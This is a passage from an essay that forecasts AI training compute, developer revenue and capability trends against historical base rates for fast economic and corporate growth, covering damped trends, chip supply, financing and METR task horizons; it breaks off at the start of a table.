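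Critics replied that the equation can't show what caused what. Better technology makes investment more profitable, so a surge in capital may result from progress. New machines also bring new techniques, and the equation may count the gains from these as capital's contribution. *Krugman and Young revisited* notes that Krugman treated efficiency growth and technical progress as the same thing.

Growth in the Asian economies did slow, by about half. In Pritchett and Summers' data, annual growth per person fell from 8.4% to 4.4% in South Korea after 1991 and from 6.8% to 3.5% in Taiwan after 1994. Singapore's fell from 7.9% to 4.2% in 1980 and then stayed near that rate for 30 years. According to Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, Krugman judged that these economies would not catch up with the West and overtake it. Singapore has since become one of the richest countries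 in the world. Krugman was right that growth would slow, but too pessimistic about how much these economies could grow first.

Training compute resembles Singapore's investment, because most of its growth has come from spending more, and the share of revenue that a developer spends on compute cannot rise forever. Better chips are the equivalent of efficiency gains in an economy.

### How rarely companies keep growing fast

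Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, examined US companies listed between 1951 and 1998. They measured sales per share, with dividends reinvested, so their figures differ somewhat from ordinary sales growth:

| Period | Annual sales growth exceeded by the top 10% | Exceeded by the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 122% |
| 5 years | 22% | 41% |
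| 10 years | 18% | 28% |

If the same companies grew fastest every year, the figures would be equally high in every row. Growth of 122% a year for ten years would multiply sales by about 2,900, but the company at the cutoff for the top 2% over ten years multiplied its sales by 11. Even these figures are probably too high, because they leave out companies that failed or were taken over.

Sales growth persists to some extent. About 6.3% of surviving companies beat the median growth rate in five consecutive years, twice as many as expected by luck. Among companies that had already beaten it for three years, 23% did so for another three, compared with 12.5% expected by luck. A record of fast growth is therefore some evidence of future growth, but beating the median is much easier than tripling in size.

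Profit growth did not persist. Only 3.0% of companies had above-median profit growth five years in a row, slightly fewer than the 3.1% expected by chance. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can keep sales growing by cutting prices or by expanding into markets where it earns little. AI revenue may likewise rise quickly for years without leaving enough profit to pay for the next round of compute.

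### OpenAI and Anthropic against the record

In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, compared this with nearly 18,900 five-year periods at US public companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion in today's money. The average growth rate was 7% a year, and none of the companies grew as fast as OpenAI projected it would.

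OpenAI then had an exceptional year, with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Reaching its 2030 target of $200 billion now required growth of 73% a year, which was less than before, but OpenAI was also larger, and larger companies tend to grow more slowly. Since 1950, no company that started with at least $6.5 billion in revenue had grown 73% a year for five years. The software company Oracle was forecasting growth of 75% a year for its cloud business, from $10 billion to $166 billion.

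Finding no such case in 18,900 periods is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. A common rule of thumb estimates the upper limit on how often an unobserved event happens by dividing three by the number of cases. That limit is about 0.02% if every period counts separately and 0.13% if every company counts once. Morgan Stanley, which published the analysis, wrote in a follow-up that nothing in past results makes OpenAI's projections unachievable.

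Anthropic's growth in a single year has already far exceeded the historical range. Its revenue rose 12-fold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), while the top 2% of companies in Chan and colleagues' data slightly more than doubled their sales in a year. A forecast that heavily damped Anthropic's growth in 2025 would have been far too low.

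Anthropic's growth is slowing, though. Its revenue roughly doubled every quarter, on average, between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It then rose 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year. Two more years at that pace would take annual revenue from $68 billion to about $1.5 trillion, more than any company's revenue today. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) will slow further, possibly sharply. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that the slowdown left some potential investors expecting a more modest valuation.

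Growth in AI developers' combined revenue can speed up even if no single developer's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) estimated that combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. That source of acceleration runs out once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total. Todd asked whether Anthropic would then keep growing tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's rate. The third-quarter figures point towards the lower rate.

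### Sudden stops that average out to a curve

A growth rate can regress to the mean gradually or all at once. Pritchett and Summers listed 28 episodes in which a country's output per person grew more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Growth then fell by a median of 4.65 percentage points, to 2.1%. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended, and only two of the other 21 were followed by faster growth.

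Those two were in South Korea and China. Counting each country's consecutive episodes as one run leaves 26 runs, of which 19 had finished. The table shows how many of the 19 were still going in a given year. The last column assumes, for simplicity, that every country grew 7% a year during its run and 2% afterwards:

| Year of the run | Countries still growing fast | Average growth of all 19 |
|---|---|---|
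| 8 | 19 | 7.0% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 12 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 16 | 2 | 2.5% |

The average growth rate fades smoothly although no single country's does, as in McKenzie and Gardner's model of trends that break. A forecast of 3.8% for the tenth year would match the group's average but not the growth of any of the 19 countries.

Once runs had lasted eight years, about 15% of them ended each year, counting the unfinished runs. Without South Korea, Taiwan and China, the figure is about a third. Both estimates are rough. The method could not detect runs shorter than eight years, so the list leaves out brief booms, and some runs recorded as lasting exactly eight years may have been shorter.

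The method also exaggerates how suddenly growth ended. It divides each country's history into periods of constant growth, so even a gradual slowdown appears as a sudden drop. China's slowdown after 2007 would probably appear as one or two sharp drops. Some slowdowns were abrupt, though. Brazil's output per person grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

Pritchett and Summers suggest that growth is more likely to stop suddenly where investors rely on arrangements with particular people in power, because investors all have to reconsider at once when those people lose power. Of 22 countries that went through a large democratic transition after a decade of above-average growth, 21 then slowed, and the median change in annual growth was a fall of 3 percentage points. AI investment depends on a few executives, lenders and chip suppliers, so it could be similarly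 fragile.

Infrastructure booms have ended even more sharply, with investment falling instead of growing more slowly. British railway investment rose from roughly 1% of national income in 1844 to nearly 7% in 1847, then fell to less than half that by 1850. US telecoms companies' investment peaked in 2000 at a little over 1% of national output and had fallen by about half by 2003. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year throughout, but the companies had built far more cable than the traffic needed. Mauboussin and Callahan count the telecoms boom among those that ended in overcapacity and bankruptcies.

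Railway spending also shows that long-term commitments can hide a change in investors' mood. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investment kept rising for two more years because Parliament had already approved the lines and shareholders had promised to pay for their shares in instalments. A forecaster who looked only at construction in 1846 would have seen a boom still under way.

Investment did not follow a damped curve in either boom, but the amount of infrastructure came closer. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845 and 6,000 in 1850, and the network kept growing after spending collapsed. Training compute depends partly on the chips a developer already owns, so it could also keep rising while investment falls. Suppose a developer's stock of chips triples every year, so it bought two-thirds of them in the past year. If it buys half as many the next year, the stock still grows by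 a third, so a crash in spending would look like a sudden slowdown on a chart of total computing power.

Whether growth fades or breaks also affects how quickly a forecaster should react to news. One weak year is a reason to lower the forecast slightly if growth fades, but it may mean the boom is over if growth breaks. In that case, a forecaster who keeps averaging the weak year with earlier ones will forecast too high for several years. Recent data give little warning of a break, so signs of trouble are more likely to appear in orders and financing.

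### Is AI a typical case?

One argument for treating AI as typical is that people have usually had good explanations for why a particular boom would last. The cycle of compute and revenue is a plausible explanation for AI growth, but the explanations for earlier booms were plausible too. In 1961 Paul Samuelson wrote in his economics textbook that the Soviet Union had a substantial chance of overtaking the United States by the 1980s. In the late 1980s many observers credited Japan's success to its industrial policy and close links between companies. But Japanese output per person rose by only 12% in total over the 20 years after 1991, and many of the same features came to look like weaknesses.

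*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes a related objection to charts of AI revenue, calling it "mysticism" to extend a trend without a causal reason for it to continue. The same objection applies to forecasts of a slowdown based only on what happened in other countries and companies. Pritchett and Summers acknowledge this. They explain that growth will slow "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does", and they are much surer that it will slow than they are about when or how.

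There are good reasons to think AI differs from these cases. Fast-growing countries were mostly catching up with richer ones, which gets harder as the gap closes. AI developers have no one ahead of them to copy, so they don't face this particular slowdown, although finding new methods may be harder than copying old ones. Any developer can also set the next record for the largest training run, so the trend can continue if one company falters, whereas a country or company in the growth statistics has to keep growing by itself. But this would not help if all the developers ran short of money at the same time, as the telecoms companies did.

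The largest difference is speed. An economy growing 9% a year would need 93 years to grow as much as training compute does in five years at its current rate. If booms end because funders lose confidence after a number of years, the relevant measure is how long the boom has lasted, and AI's six years of fivefold annual growth are not yet unusual. If they end because growth runs into limits of size, the relevant measure is total growth. Training compute has grown roughly 15,000-fold since 2020, more than any country on the list; China's output per person rose 16-fold in 33 years. This suggests that the limits found in national economies are of little use for predicting where compute will stop growing.

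The risk that funders change their minds is easier to apply to AI. A 15% chance of stopping each year is a better starting point than a third, because the 15% estimate includes South Korea, Taiwan and China, where governments and companies sustained heavy investment for decades. At 15% a year, the chance of five more years without a break is 44%.

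## AI training compute: what keeps it growing and what could slow it

Training compute will probably grow close to its recent pace for another year, because developers have already ordered many of the chips and lenders have financed many of the buildings. After that, growth is more likely to slow. Developers have enlarged their training runs partly by making them last longer and by using a rising share of the world's chips, and both could reach their limits around 2030 or earlier. Growth could also stop abruptly, because some of the companies paying for the chips now spend more than their operations bring in.

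### Three parts of fivefold growth

The cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 times that Epoch AI measures directly.

Cost rises both because developers use more chips and because they use them for longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves growth of 2.5 times a year in the value of the chips working on a run at any moment:

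| Part | Growth per year | Share of total growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips in use | 2.5 times | 56% |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times | 20% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 24% |

The match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. The data on training compute and run length go back to 2020, but the data on performance per dollar start in 2023. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's analysis of run length used a lower growth rate for performance per dollar, 1.35 times a year.

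Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. A run of that size may well exist, since developers seldom publish these figures, but the public evidence for fivefold growth comes mostly from earlier years.

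### Why to damp each part separately

A forecaster who damps total compute assumes that all three parts fade together. But chips would go on improving for some time if budgets stopped rising, while the length of runs is likely to stop growing at a fairly predictable point. The table compares damping the total with treating each part separately, starting from growth of 5.2 times a year:

| Forecast | After five years | After ten years |
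|---|---|---|
| Straight trend | 3,900 times | 15 million times |
| Total damped at φ = 0.8 | 85 times | 360 times |
| Value of chips damped at φ = 0.8, run length grows for one more year, performance per dollar keeps its trend | 120 times | 2,000 times |

The two damped forecasts are close after five years but differ by more than a factor of five after ten. In the last row, better chips provide about a quarter of the growth at the start and more than half by the fifth year, because the other parts have faded or stopped. No single φ applied to total growth can reproduce that shift. The effect is similar to giving the damping formula a long-run growth rate of 1.49 times a year.

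Separate forecasts are also easier to correct. If training runs stop getting longer in 2027, total compute will grow more slowly, even with investors as keen as ever. Someone who tracks only the total might mistake this for the end of the investment boom.

The parts are not independent, though. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, so a collapse in spending would eventually slow the improvement in chips. It could also leave a glut that made existing chips cheaper. The case for splitting the forecast comes from arithmetic, not from the forecasting competitions, which did not test it on anything like compute.

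### The limit on run length

A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start training early and use the extra time, or start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35 times. A run that starts a year later is therefore about 4.05 times as productive per dollar. For a run lasting L years:

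useful work ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (range 6 to 14 months). If the trend in run length continues, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

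Faster research would lower the limit on the length of training runs. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run would be under six months. AI that speeds up AI research could therefore shorten training runs, even as it made each operation more useful.

Short training runs may face a further limit, because spreading a run over more chips means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and growth of fivefold a year from July 2025 would reach it in late 2027. Longer runs or faster connections between chips would raise this limit.

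### A growing share of the world's chips

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023 following ChatGPT's success. Capital spending at the five largest cloud companies is rising about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and chip performance per dollar is improving 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, so these two trends are enough to explain the growth in computing power sold.

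Epoch AI sees some sign that chip output is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not appeared in Nvidia's sales figures for the quarter ending in July. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, Google's partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

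If the compute used in frontier runs grows 5 times a year and chip output grows 2.5 times, the runs' share of output doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this cannot continue indefinitely. How long it can last depends on the starting share.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 30% of this capacity, as in an example from Epoch AI, the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations a year. A training run the size of Grok 4 would take 0.33% of that.

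An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, assumed that one company could gather 10 to 40% of the available chips and run them for up to nine months, which would use 7.5 to 30% of a year's capacity. If the largest run's share of capacity starts at 0.33% and doubles every year, it would reach 7.5% in mid-2030 and 30% in mid-2032. If a developer had secretly done a run twice as large by the end of 2025, both dates would come a year earlier. Training at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would delay them by about a year.

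Developers' total compute, which also has to serve customers and run experiments, could hit a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents the five largest developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
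| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If all five developers grew that fast while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world by the end of 2027. If only OpenAI and Anthropic grew that fast, the two would need every chip by mid-2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because cloud customers, advertising systems and other kinds of AI use many of the same chips.

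Even then, developers could enlarge their biggest runs by cutting back on other uses of compute. A run the size of Grok 4 would take only about 3% of the computing that OpenAI's December 2025 chips could do in a year. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. It therefore has room to expand a single run tenfold, but it would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

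The size of the largest training run depends on how developers use their chips as well as how many they have. GPT-5 used less compute in its first stage of training than its predecessor did, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported, although OpenAI's total compute was growing rapidly at the time.

### What the commitments cover

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total consists of about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some leases run for 30 years, and some orders are for things other than data centres, such as content.

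The total looks smaller next to what these companies spend each year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026, excluding Oracle, at $720–740 billion. The upper figure is about 1.8 times the $416 billion that Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives for 2025. If spending grew 70% a year, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.1 trillion in 2028. Even if all $1.9 trillion of orders were for AI and came due as soon as possible, they would cover only 2027 and less than a third of 2028. If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level, they would cover about two and a half years.

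Anthropic's expansion has more definite dates. The company announced a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, with $34.5 billion committed for Google's chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and about $24 billion of it should be paid out by summer 2027. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

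Starting construction on a large AI data centre commits a company to less spending than it might seem. Servers make up about 60% of the centre's lifetime cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the company can order them after construction has begun. The site could therefore open on time with fewer chips than planned, or with older ones.

### Rivalry and revenue

Rivalry discourages any one developer from slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk with their spending. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI later presented its larger supply of compute to investors as an advantage. In 2026 Anthropic signed several large deals for more compute, including one to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to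 $15 billion a year.

That deal moved chips from one developer to another without adding any to the world's supply. By May 2026, an hour of chip time also cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. When chips are scarce, rivalry increases spending more than it increases compute.

Revenue is a more durable source of growth, because a developer that earns more can buy more compute without persuading new investors. In simple terms:

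compute spending = revenue × share of revenue spent on compute + outside money

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. Its revenue has grown faster than its compute spending, so it depends less on outside money than it did a year ago. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. By August its revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year, so it still needed outside money to cover its compute spending, even before any other expenses.

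Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to read much into this slowdown. The combined figure is also imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

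Revenue can't keep growing this fast indefinitely if the growth comes from new customers adopting existing abilities, because those customers will eventually run out. If each new ability attracts its own customers, growth can last as long as the models keep improving. ChatGPT's launch raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which do programming tasks largely on their own, may have caused a similar surge in 2026 that has yet to slow.

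This cycle cannot run at full speed for a decade. Revenue that tripled every year would match the size of today's world economy in about six years (You and Bye). Growth in compute spending must eventually slow along with revenue growth, unless outsiders keep adding more money.

### Longer build times

Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that compute growth would soon slow came from Edelman and Ho, who estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the delay between planning a project and using it. Larger projects need things that take longer to build:

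| What the developer needs | Size of its investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about six months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

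Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. When Edelman and Ho made their projection, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for lengthening lead times, Edelman and Ho expected it around 2035.

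The gap is five years because the delays accumulate. If they did not, a delay of one year per tenfold increase would add less than two years. If each 2.2-fold expansion takes about four months longer than the previous one, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives about ten years after 2025, which roughly reproduces the gap. Annual growth falls from 2.2 times to about 1.3 times over that period, close to what a damped trend with φ = 0.9 would give. Unlike a standard damped trend, this path has no upper limit.

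Edelman and Ho allowed for several exceptions:

- The argument applies to a developer's total compute. Training runs could still grow fivefold for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share.
- Some projects go much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money.
- Better ways to predict what a model will earn would let investors commit sooner.
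- A government crash programme or automated construction could shorten lead times.

They also thought each tenfold increase might add only about four months instead of eight, although their main estimate was a full year. With four months, the same calculation puts the trillion-dollar cluster around 2032.

So far, Edelman and Ho's forecast looks too pessimistic. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about three times its 2025 level, so growth has sped up. They expected Meta's Hyperion, their example of a long lead time, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it by January 2028. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

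The longest delay in their table, for new chip factories, has not been tested yet. Money also cannot always shorten a delay. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

### Borrowing and the risk of a sudden stop

The largest cloud companies used to pay for new data centres from their own income, but their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year while their operating cash flow has grown only about 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that, on these trends, their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It projected that Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had reached it by October 2026.

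If the two totals were equal in the third quarter of 2026, at roughly $210 billion each, and both trends continued, the companies would need about $400 billion a year in outside money by autumn 2027 and $1.2 trillion a year by autumn 2028. Most hold large reserves that could cover some of this. They are also still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

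Outside funding can fall faster than income from established businesses. Reuters reported sharp falls in AI share prices in November 2026, as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. It also reported a Bank of England warning that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but they don't cancel orders that companies have already placed.

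Suppliers' guarantees make it easier for AI developers to keep investing in good times, but in a crash they would pass developers' losses on to the suppliers. In Anthropic's financing, lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on a smaller part that has no guarantee and is repaid after the rest. Google gives similar support to the data centre loans. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion just as it was losing a major customer.

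US export controls on AI chips are a smaller threat to the size of the largest training runs. They limit what Chinese developers can buy, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. But American developers have most of the compute at the frontier, and while chips are scarce, they can buy the ones that Chinese developers can't. The controls could slow growth, though, by reducing the sales that pay for new chip factories.

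### One, three and ten years ahead

There is good reason not to damp the first year of growth, because it depends mostly on decisions that companies have already made. The chips for late 2027 are largely on order, and the data centres for them are under construction. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year, and its computing power faster still because chips keep getting more efficient. Frontier training runs could grow fivefold over the year if developers also gave them a larger share of their chips.

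Construction under way today will determine only part of the supply of compute in late 2029, three years from now. Data centers take about two years to build, so companies can still start, enlarge or cancel much of the capacity they will use then, and they will choose most of the chips for it later. Companies could upgrade existing chip factories in time, but a new advanced factory started today would take four to five years. The long wait for new factories makes a great acceleration unlikely, but growth could still collapse.

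Analysts expect spending to level off by then. The consensus in Vanguard's chart rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. This flattening after a steep rise looks much like the International Energy Agency's solar projections, and analysts have already been too cautious about AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (December 2025) reported a common forecast of 36% growth for 2026. The consensus for that year then rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

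No existing commitment determines how much compute developers will use in ten years, but today's growth is almost impossible to sustain for that long. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in less than nine. Epoch AI says compute can keep growing at the present rate only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy, which is possible but would be a break with the past.

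Training compute will therefore most likely keep growing fast, then slow in steps. Suppose it grows 5 times in the first year. Runs then stop getting longer, and growth falls to 3.6 times a year in the second and third years. In the fourth and fifth years, the largest runs can no longer take a rising share of the world's chips, and growth falls to 2.5 times a year. After five years, training compute is about 400 times today's level, close to the 377 times that a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives. The date of the last step is uncertain, because developers could postpone it by taking chips away from customers and experiments.

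If spending on training runs instead stopped growing after two years, better chips alone would then multiply compute by 1.49 each year. Compute after five years would be about 60 times today's level, a little below the 76 times projected with φ = 0.8.

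## AI capability trends: tests of straight, slowing and accelerating curves

AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than its long-run trend implied. A damped forecast made in early 2025 would have been too low by a factor of three or more about a year later, and a straight extrapolation would also have been too low. Curves that slow, hold steady or accelerate fit the recent data about equally well, so it is less clear what to forecast from here. Some researchers think the speed-up was a catch-up that will end, while others think AI has begun to speed up its own development.

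### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later measurements of AI capability. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's task horizon on a log scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Growth it describes | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant | No |
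| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group | Yes, from one group to the other |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant before and after the bend | Yes, once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Speeds up, but less and less | No |
| Quadratic | Speeds up by the same amount each year | No |
| Power law | Speeds up | No |
| Exponential | Speeds up by a fixed percentage | No |
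| Hyperbolic | Speeds up without limit by a certain date | No |

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the early part of a series, with at least four or five data points, and compared the curve's predictions with all later data. This first fit used ECI scores up to June 2024 and task horizons up to January 2024. Epoch AI then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until the data ran out. Before looking at the results, it chose the prediction error over the six months after the fitted data as its main score.

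Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four different ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

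A single straight line did best on the WeirdML index. Progress there may not have sped up because developers have not focused their recent training on the restricted conditions it tests. But the index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to rule out a moderate change in pace. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

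This is good evidence against extending the pre-2024 trend but little evidence for or against damping, because Epoch AI didn't test a damped trend. It restricted the five smooth curves so that they could accelerate or stay straight but not slow down. The two curves made of straight pieces could switch to a lower rate but couldn't slow gradually.

Over six months, a damped trend would have been hard to tell from a straight one anyway. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, a straight line adds 7 points in that time, and a damped trend with φ = 0.8 a year adds about 6. One new model can easily move the index by more than that difference.

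Which curve performs best also depends on hindsight. In June 2024 no developer had released a reasoning model, so no forecaster would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. Growth along each of the two lines was steady, and the largest errors came from the switch between them. McKenzie and Gardner's model of trends that break at random describes this pattern fairly well, except that in their model a new slope is equally likely to point up or down, while the biggest break in AI capability so far made the slope steeper.

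### Slowing curves on the same data

METR's task horizons are compatible with very different futures. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed them with a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted about equally well but gave different dates for when models would complete very long tasks half the time:

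| Growth of ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These abilities are on a log-like scale, so the straight line means that the task horizon doubles at a constant pace, about every 4.3 months. The curve that levels off is the closest of the four to a damped trend, and the data were not enough to rule it out. But the power law, which could bend either way, fit best when it bent upward, which is some evidence against a slowdown. A commenter from METR suggested that data going back to 2019 would separate the curves better, but a refit with those data changed little.

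Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (also titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*) that the slowdown is already visible. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025, and every later month adds less than the one before. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. That comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

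New measurements soon contradicted this version. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. The longest horizon in the data was just under three hours, for a model released five months after that point, so the ceiling could not be much above six hours. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the same month as the paper. METR had revised its tasks in between, but this raised the earlier three-hour figure only to about four, which is too small a change to reconcile the curve with the new measurement.

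Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. As improvement in base models levels off, gains in reasoning keep the total growing roughly exponentially. The fit put the fastest growth in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The total levels off once reasoning does, unless another technique of similar importance arrives.

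On this view, a long exponential trend consists of separate breakthroughs that happened to follow one another closely. Whether to damp the trend depends on how soon to expect the next breakthrough, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle this. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are.

### A forecast from early 2025

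A hindcast gives a more direct test of damping. In March 2025 METR reported that the task horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. METR's first estimate of its horizon was about an hour, while besthub.dev's *Anthropic Warns* gives one and a half hours. The forecasts below start from the higher figure, which helps the ones that turned out too low:

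| Forecast made from February 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
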